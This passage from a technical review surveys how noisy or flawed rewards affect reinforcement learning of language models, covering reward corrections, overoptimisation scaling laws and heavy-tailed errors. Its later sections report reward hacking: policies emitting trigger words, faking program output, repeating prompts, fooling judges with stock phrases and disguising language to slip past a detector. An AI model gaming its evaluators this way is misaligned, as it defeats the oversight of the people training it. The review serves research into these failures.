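El Mansouri and colleagues offer two ways to do this. One uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The other keeps the division but uses an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without errors. To test the first version, they trained small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and randomly flipped verdicts on individual answers. Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% with clean rewards and the following scores with noisy ones:

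| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% |

The correction recovered about half of the loss when J was 0.5 or 0.3, but less than a third when J was 0.1, where the correction's variance is highest.

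With Dr. GRPO, correcting the rewards only divides every advantage by J, so it can't change which answers gain probability from a given group. It does make the reward larger relative to the KL penalty. At a J of 0.7, corrected training has the same optimum as uncorrected training with β cut by 30%, so in principle a designer could get much the same benefit by weakening the penalty and adjusting the learning rate. The correction does more if the error rates differ between questions and the designer knows each question's rates, because it then restores the balance between questions.

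El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the method with existing reward models. To estimate the models' error rates, they set aside 20% of the training questions and corrupted half of the correct answers, for instance by changing numbers. One reward model accepted 2% of the wrong answers and rejected 39% of the right ones. Correcting for this raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%, the largest gain in these tests. The other gains with Dr. GRPO were between 2.3 and 4.5 points in mathematics and between 0.1 and 1.5 points in programming.

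These gains are hard to interpret because scores seem to vary a good deal between runs. El Mansouri and colleagues tested correcting the rewards while keeping GRPO's usual normalisation. By the algebra above, this should be the same as no correction, yet accuracy was 72.8% with the correction and 76.5% without it. They take the drop as evidence that the correction needs both of its parts. The drop could equally be variation between runs, in which case that variation would be about as large as most of the reported gains.

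*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. The backward correction uses the formula above. The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It gives each passing answer a weight equal to that rate, and each failing answer a weight equal to the rate minus 1. With a false negative rate of 0.2, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A right answer then has an average weight of 0, and a wrong one has an average weight of −0.7 if the false positive rate is 0.1. The forward correction never divides by J, so a small J doesn't inflate the variance. In training, the weights replace GRPO's normalised advantages.

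Cai and colleagues injected errors at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and tested the results on six mathematics benchmarks. Both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with clean rewards. The forward correction was less sensitive to a wrong estimate of the error rate. In a harder test, the false negative rate was 5% for answers in a standard format and 45% for answers in an unusual one, while the false positive rate was 20% for both. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 20.3 to 17.6, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2 and the forward correction to 31.9.

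It isn't clear how much of that improvement comes from removing errors. The forward weights of +0.2 and −0.8 are the original rewards of 1 and 0 with 0.8 subtracted from each, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update in this kind of training. The normalisation does change, however. If every answer to a question fails, GRPO learns nothing from it, while the forward correction makes all those answers less likely. This may explain much of the 14-point gap between uncorrected and corrected training. The uncorrected result is also puzzling, because theory predicts improvement for both the standard format, where J was 0.75, and the unusual one, where it was 0.35.

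With a real rule-based checker, the gains were smaller. Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by sending some rejected answers to a small language-model verifier. Using this estimate in the forward correction raised the average scores of four models by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Studies that injected random errors without correcting them have reached very different conclusions. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on short Python problems, each with three tests. In some runs they flipped every test result for a whole group of answers, and in others they chose individual answers or individual test results. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv et al., 2025), which Gupta and Joshi summarise, flipped all the rewards for some mathematics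 questions. The costs range from almost nothing to total failure:

| Study and model | What the errors flipped | J | Loss compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 20% of whole groups | 0.6 | Less than 1 point |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 30% of whole groups | 0.4 | 2.0 points |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 10% of individual answers | 0.8 | 3.6 points |
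| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 3.8 points |
| Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 30% of questions | 0.4 | Training collapsed |
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Random verdicts | 0.3 | 4.8 to 6.2 points |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | Individual answers | 0.3 | 0.2 points |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | Individual answers | 0.1 | 30.7 points |

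J alone doesn't predict these losses. One reason is that flipping a whole group's results has a different effect from flipping individual answers. Flipping every result in a group exactly reverses its advantages. If this happens to 10% of groups, 90% of updates point one way and 10% the other, which leaves 80% of the clean signal on average. Flipping individual answers can also create a signal where there should be none. Suppose a policy gives eight wrong answers to a question. A whole-group flip gives all eight the same reward, so their advantages stay at zero. If each wrong answer instead has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 57% chance that at least one passes. If only one passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65, though it is no better than the others. These updates cancel out over time, but they make training noisier.

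Plesner and colleagues' conclusions are more cautious than their title. With 20% of groups flipped, their 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. The comparison with individual flips mostly uses one or two runs per setting, and validation used 90 problems. They also redrew the errors each time a question came up, so no question had the same wrong verdict throughout training.

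The largest losses may partly reflect the training setup. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data and with a KL penalty, both of which can turn slower learning into a lower final score. They also left out GRPO's clipping rule, and Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points.

The model also matters, in ways that J doesn't capture. Llama-3.1-8B's collapse at a J of 0.4 contradicts the simple theory. So does a result in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025), where entirely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for real rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

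Researchers still disagree about the cause. Training may have strengthened useful habits that the Qwen model already had, or the model may have seen the benchmark before. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the model received 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. Lv and colleagues' main result also uses a Qwen model and MATH-500, so it is weak evidence that other models would tolerate 40% errors.

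### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

A different kind of error comes from the answer key. Earlier results had suggested that training a model on a key made up entirely of its own wrong answers did little harm. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this kind of training, starting with a dataset from *Spurious Rewards* that used supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as labels. They found that at least 16% of these labels were right, because some problems had several valid answers and the checker had missed equivalent forms.

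They removed those labels and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of contest problems. Across all the benchmarks, the gap grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with half the labels wrong, and it didn't help even though they supplied the true error rates, which a designer would normally have to estimate. They also tried four other proposed improvements to GRPO. All five methods finished between 3.1 and 7.3 points below training on clean labels, and none consistently beat ordinary GRPO.

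Correcting rewards with average error rates does not solve the problem of wrong labels. On a question with a wrong label, every right answer fails, so the false negative rate is 1. If half of the model's wrong answers match the label, the false positive rate is 0.5 and J, which is 1 minus both rates, is −0.5. On a question with a correct label, J is 1. If half the questions have wrong labels, the average rates are 0.5 for false negatives and 0.25 for false positives, which gives a J of 0.25 that appears usable. But a correction based on those averages changes every question's rewards in the same way, so on the mislabelled questions, a wrong answer that matches the label still earns more than the right one. To correct the rewards on those questions, the designer would have to know which labels were wrong, and could then fix or remove them instead.

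Labels taken from the model's own mistakes are especially easy to learn, because the model already tends to give those answers. During training, its average reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones. Its answers also became less varied, much as they do when a model trains on its own majority vote. The trained model did better than the original with one attempt per problem, but its success rate was up to 6.1 points lower with several attempts.

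Under the simple theory, accuracy should collapse when J is negative, but it didn't here. A likely reason is that the model also learned to present its final answer in the required format, which improved its benchmark scores. Rewarding the format alone worked about as well as training on the wrong labels, or better. Training on random labels was worse than either and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started.

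Zhu and Kang argue that experiments with random flips are a poor guide to rule-based verifiers. Such a verifier judges a given answer the same way every time, so its mistakes don't average out when the policy repeats an answer. That seems right for faulty answer keys and rigid checkers, but random flips may be a reasonable model of a human or language-model judge whose verdicts on the same answer vary.

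Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. One researcher rewrote each faulty example and a second checked the result. They then trained five models, ranging from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on the corrected set. The original examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. With the forward correction, the models still finished 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on the corrected set.

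## Why does training find and amplify the errors in a reward?

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward estimate is too high. Choosing the highest-scoring answer favours both good answers and overestimated ones, so the chosen answer is usually worse than its score suggests, even when the errors are random. Training then makes similar answers more common, along with whatever raised their scores.

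### What selection does by itself

Suppose the true rewards of a policy's answers follow a normal distribution with an average of 0, and each estimate adds an independent, normally distributed error that also averages 0. The average true reward of answers with a given estimate then lies on a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of r* and r̂ divided by the variance of r̂. Because the error is independent of r*, the covariance is var(r*) and the variance of r̂ is var(r*) + var(error). So

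average r* at a given r̂ = r̂ · var(r*) / (var(r*) + var(error))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this result and show that it holds approximately for other errors if they stay within a narrow range. In best-of-n selection, if the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen answer has these average rewards:

| Answers to choose from | Estimated reward, error SD 1 | True reward, error SD 1 | Estimated reward, error SD 2 | True reward, error SD 2 |
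|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2.30 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.95 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

Half of the apparent gain is real when errors vary as much as the true rewards, but only a fifth is real when they vary twice as much. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers with the noisier reward produces a smaller real gain than choosing the best of 16 with a perfect reward, which would give a gain of 1.77 standard deviations of the true reward.

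Still, the true reward rises in every column as n grows. If independent, normally distributed errors were the only problem, a designer could make n as large as they liked, and the gain would just be smaller than expected.

A reward model's errors also persist during training. Like mistakes in an answer key, they don't average out when the policy repeats an answer, so the policy can keep earning an undeserved reward.

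### When very large errors are not rare enough

The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. A normal distribution has a light tail. Suppose the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, while the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. The error exceeds 10 once in 1,000 answers, but the true reward does so less than once in 10²³. Almost any answer that scores above 10 therefore does so because of a large error. Answers scoring above 3 have an average true reward of about 1.3. Above 10 the average is about 0.3, and above 100 it is about 0.03, which is barely higher than the average for answers chosen at random.

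*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected answers falls back to its starting value as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The usual protection is the KL penalty, but Kwa and colleagues show that it can fail when the starting policy's estimated rewards have a heavy tail. For any target average estimated reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target within that divergence. In the example above, only about one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time raises its average estimated reward by about 10 or more, at a KL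 divergence of 0.15. A policy that instead produces answers with errors above a million, once in 100,000 answers, would gain at least as much at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. Nearly all of its answers would be the same as before, so on average they would be no better.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the estimated reward and the KL divergence both grow, in which case the true reward may grow too. They are more worried about designs that cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to keep it near a target. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. But they acknowledge that the error and the true reward don't seem to be independent in practice. For example, they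 wouldn't be if a reward model overrated long answers and long answers also tended to be better.

Researchers tested two open reward models for heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, which suggests a light tail, but its scores for random strings of word fragments were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found little that would raise a policy's average reward. Producing the best string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average by less than 0.03. These tests measured the tail of the reward, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error.

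Two analyses from 2026 reach more specific conclusions by making further assumptions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which increases much more when a policy makes a very rare answer common. The two policies in the example would have order-2 Rényi divergences of about 11.5 and 18.4, so relying on rarer errors no longer reduces the divergence. They prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits how far the estimated reward can rise. Their proof assumes that the probability of a reward above t shrinks at least as fast as an exponential of some power of t, which allows fairly heavy tails but excludes the 1/x³ in the example. In their experiments, Rényi penalties also kept the estimated reward closer to a more trusted one than the KL penalty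 did.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) studies selection among a model's answers without training and assumes rewards between 0 and 1. It uses "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. Its upper bounds on the loss of true reward suggest that best-of-n is reasonable when high scores are rare, and that a more cautious rule is better when they are common.

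### How the true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure overoptimisation carefully. Measuring it with people would have required a very large number of judgments, so they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, and called it the gold reward.

1. The gold model compared pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher, which produced 100,000 comparisons.
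2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons.
3. They optimised a policy against each small model, with either best-of-n or PPO.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model, which had played no part in the optimisation.

As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's score set to 0, they are

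best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The second formula fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers, and return to zero at d = 4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it also predicted results up to n = 60,000.

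Independent, normally distributed errors alone can't explain why the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They interpret b as a measure of this weakness, and b decreased smoothly as the reward model grew. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

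A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold reward at any given divergence, although this may depend on the experiment's settings.

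For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selection chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a confused answer about a tornado, which the small reward model scored highest but the gold model scored at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose a long definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures the gap between the two reward models, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the gap between the gold model and what people want.

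Later work has extended these curves to other methods and newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula may not be meaningful. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the law. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to train reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Because the study again treats a model's score as the truth, it reveals little about errors that the gold model shares with the reward models.

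### Errors among the best answers

Errors on good answers matter most, because training makes those answers more common. The policy that maximises the standard objective multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r̂/β). If r̂ runs from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the factor for an answer with a reward of 0.9 is about 55 times the factor for one with 0.5. Misranking two bad answers hardly affects the outcome.

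Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work this out for four patterns of error. They express each answer's true reward as its rank among the starting policy's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The reward model may mix up the ranks but still uses every value equally often. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and the average true reward equals the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy. In the four patterns, the reward model ranks everything correctly, reverses the order of the worst answers, reverses the order of the best answers, or reverses everything. Their formula gives these win rates when the reversed part is half of the answers:

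| β | KL divergence | All correct | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 65.7% | 63.4% | 59.7% | 34.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 80.7% | 79.2% | 63.2% | 19.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90.0% | 89.8% | 59.5% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 52.0% | 2.0% |

With the best half reversed, the win rate rises and then falls, much like the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments, whereas reversing the worst half introduces an error that stronger optimisation makes irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues also find that ranking the top 10% correctly is enough to approach the best possible win rate at moderate KL divergence.

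In this model, the estimated reward depends only on the true reward, so two equally good answers always get the same score. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores breaks this assumption and could rank a bad answer at the top. Mistakes about bad answers are therefore harmless only when they leave those answers near the bottom of the ranking.

To rank the best answers more accurately, a designer needs examples of excellent answers, which the starting policy rarely writes. Stronger models can supply them, but a reward model trained on their answers may learn to recognise their style. Zhang and colleagues use rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, such as naming the correct diagnosis. A language model checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

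Their method first asks GPT-4.1 to write a rubric from the prompt. It then scores a pool of strong answers, takes the top two, and asks GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them. Those differences become new or refined criteria, and the process repeats. The researchers used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model:

| How the rubric was made | General prompts | Health | Finance |
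|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of great answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four pairs from varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The figures are win rates. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the winners. This was deliberate, because it removes any disagreement between the source of the reward and the final judge, but it also means that the win rates can't reveal criteria that GPT-4.1 rewards but people don't value. The scores on two professional benchmarks are more independent because human experts wrote the rubrics. Between the first and last rows of the table, these scores rose from 0.300 to 0.351 in health and from 0.269 to 0.302 in finance.

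### What happens when researchers plant an error

A verifier that pays only 0 or 1 can't produce extreme rewards, so heavy tails are not the problem there. Training can still exploit it if some wrong answers reliably pass. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by planting errors in a perfect verifier for arithmetic. The problems were sums of decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and the researchers trained two small models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Accuracy on new problems was as follows:

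| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
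| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors and the rejected format mostly delayed learning. A policy can escape a systematic false negative by writing its answers another way, but the answers still have to be correct. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

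Accepting near misses stopped learning early. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass. All the answers to a question then usually got the same reward, which left no training signal.

The two trigger words had such different effects because the models used them differently. The model put "Certainly" at the start of an otherwise normal solution. With "python", it wrote something resembling a program, invented the program's output and gave that as its answer. Training rewarded this habit every time, and the model stopped doing the arithmetic.

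The researchers also made the "python" error produce a reward only some of the time. At 80%, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. A plausible explanation is that when the trigger is always rewarded, a wrong answer containing it receives as much reward as a right one. When it is rewarded half the time, a right answer receives twice as much on average, so training favors solving the problem.

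#### Predicting the damage

Egashira and colleagues propose that the damage from a trigger depends on how often the starting policy produces it and on whether answers containing it tend to be right. They measure the second factor by the trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, calculated with the true reward, of the answers that contain the trigger. For example, if one of four answers to a question is right, its advantage is +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. A phrase that appears in two of the wrong answers then has a conditional advantage of −0.58, while a phrase that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer has +0.58.

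The team tested about 60 three-token phrases, training one OLMo model for each. Four of them show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Share of starting answers | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A common phrase associated with wrong answers causes collapse. In the first run, the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. A phrase associated with right answers causes a plateau, whether it is common or fairly rare, because the policy picks it up while learning to solve the problems. A rarer phrase associated with wrong answers tends to disappear before training can reinforce it.

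This explains why the same error can be harmless for one model and disastrous for another. When the team started from a model already trained to follow instructions, the "python" error had no effect because the model never wrote the word during training. The rule is only a tendency, and single words followed it less consistently than phrases. Applying the rule also requires knowing the true reward for a sample of answers.

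The initial error rate is a poor substitute for this information. The researchers halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This verifier made fewer errors at the start but did more damage, especially to OLMo, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The factor J, which describes how random errors weaken the signal, would not capture this difference because it depends only on error rates.

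### Errors that nobody planted

Gupta and Joshi collect cases in which training found errors already in the verifier. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2026), a language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase about reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of such a phrase. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li et al., 2026) trained policies on mathematics with a judge that answered only yes or no. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

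Programs that check a substitute for the real goal have similar weaknesses. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff et al., 2026), models were supposed to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether they labelled the examples correctly. The policy learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and from about step 250 its measured reward diverged from its true reward.

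Other natural errors did little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained models on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points but did not change accuracy on held-out problems, and they did not become more common over 800 steps. Presumably the policy could not learn any single habit that would get wrong programs past those tests.

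Policies may take time to exploit even a known bias. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang et al., 2026), researchers gave judges eight artificial biases. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are very rare at first. Random errors mostly slow learning, and systematic errors that the policy can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or do limited damage. The rate still matters within each kind, as the weaker "python" trigger showed.

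The controlled experiments support this conclusion well, but the evidence as a whole covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and the policies rarely have more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results come from a single training run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and saw the same pattern, but they used the same arithmetic task.

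These gaps matter because exploitation depends on what a policy can already do. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3.1-8B largely did not exploit a flawed reward, even after training on examples that included exploits, while Qwen models of similar size did. More capable policies may produce triggers that these small ones never did, or may solve the task so reliably that a trigger offers little advantage. For long tasks in which a model uses tools, Gupta and Joshi found audits of verifiers but no studies of how their errors affect training.

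## How does the error change over time?

The errors that Egashira and colleagues planted in their verifier stayed the same throughout training. In practice, the relation between the estimated and the true reward can change over time. The policy may start writing answers unlike those the reward was built for. People or the platform may change, so a click or a rating no longer means what it used to. The system may also change what people want, which alters the true reward.

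Each of these needs a different remedy. A designer can tell them apart by asking people to relabel a stored set of old outputs. If the new labels differ from the old ones, people or their circumstances have changed. If the labels match but the reward is inaccurate for the policy's latest outputs, the policy has changed. To find out whether the system caused a change in people, the designer needs a comparison group that didn't use it.

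### When the policy's outputs change

A judge can become less accurate without changing. Suppose it wrongly passes 10% of bad short answers and 60% of bad long ones. If one in ten of the policy's bad answers is long, the judge passes 15% of all bad answers. If training makes eight in ten of the bad answers long, the judge passes 50%.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks whether the error changes during training by grading the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A bias that adds the same amount to every answer keeps the gap between the two scores constant, so a widening gap suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge's errors. But a fixed bias towards longer answers can also widen the gap as answers get longer. The stronger judge may have such biases too, so the gap alone doesn't show which judge is wrong.

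Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a judge's errors changed during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge, which decided which criteria an answer met, was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in others. Every 25 iterations, they identified the criteria that the judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

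| Judge used in training | Subject | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | Between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | Between 19% and 28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts were false passes. That figure isn't directly comparable with the table, because it covers all verdicts rather than only new credits, but an audit before training would have given little warning of what followed. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong credits in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

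These percentages could rise without any exploitation. Once the policy meets most of the criteria it can, real improvements become rare, while the judge's random mistakes keep producing new credits. But random mistakes wouldn't keep raising the average reward, and GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

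The judges' mistakes became more frequent during training, but the kinds of mistakes stayed the same. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit into three groups of similar size. The judge had either accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted something only loosely related. The proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as the other judge. The policy apparently learned to write more of the kinds of answers that the judge already misjudged.

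*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar change in other medical models. It compared a judge from the same model family as the training judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using physician criteria that had not been used in training. The share of criteria on which the first judge passed an answer but DeepSeek rejected it rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterwards. One answer about a baby with a fever was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of its physician criteria.

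Even if a judge's accuracy stays constant, its rubric can leave out something important. Gupta and Joshi found that after a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B, judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined.

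#### Better policies make less obvious mistakes

A policy can also become harder to judge as it improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had the same models judge the solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. This is probably because stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain look convincing. Harder problems don't seem to explain the drop, since how often verifiers caught wrong answers had no clear relation to difficulty.

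If the verifier passes every right answer, this drop lowers J, the factor by which random errors weaken the training signal, from 0.68 to 0.17. A designer could easily miss the change, because the share of approved answers that are wrong can fall at the same time. If the weaker model gets half its answers right and the stronger one gets 80% right, that share falls from 24% to 17%, even though each wrong answer is far more likely to pass.

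Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one model at different stages of training. For verifiers that have an answer key, Gupta and Joshi regard this kind of drift as a hypothesis. But they cite a direct case from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025), in which a reward model that graded individual reasoning steps, fixed before training began, lost accuracy as training went on. Rewards based on the policy's own majority vote also lose accuracy as the policy changes.

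A stronger verifier may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that, with strong generators, filtering answers with GPT-4o had no real advantage over using the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In the medical runs, however, the stronger judge made a large difference. This may be because a rubric lists what the judge should check, while a verifier without an answer key has to find a subtle mistake in a long solution.

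### When a signal changes its meaning

A signal can also lose its value while the policy stays the same. Milli and colleagues give the example of Twitter, where watching a video presumably became a weaker sign of interest after videos began to play automatically.

Suppose half of all videos have value to the user. Before autoplay, people watch 60% of the valuable ones and 10% of the others, so a watched video has an 86% chance of having value. Afterwards they watch 80% and 60%, and the chance falls to 57%. A system that still uses the old figure overrates every watched video by 29 points, and it will favour videos that hold people's attention for the few seconds it takes to scroll past. (The numbers are invented, since Milli and colleagues did not measure the effect.)

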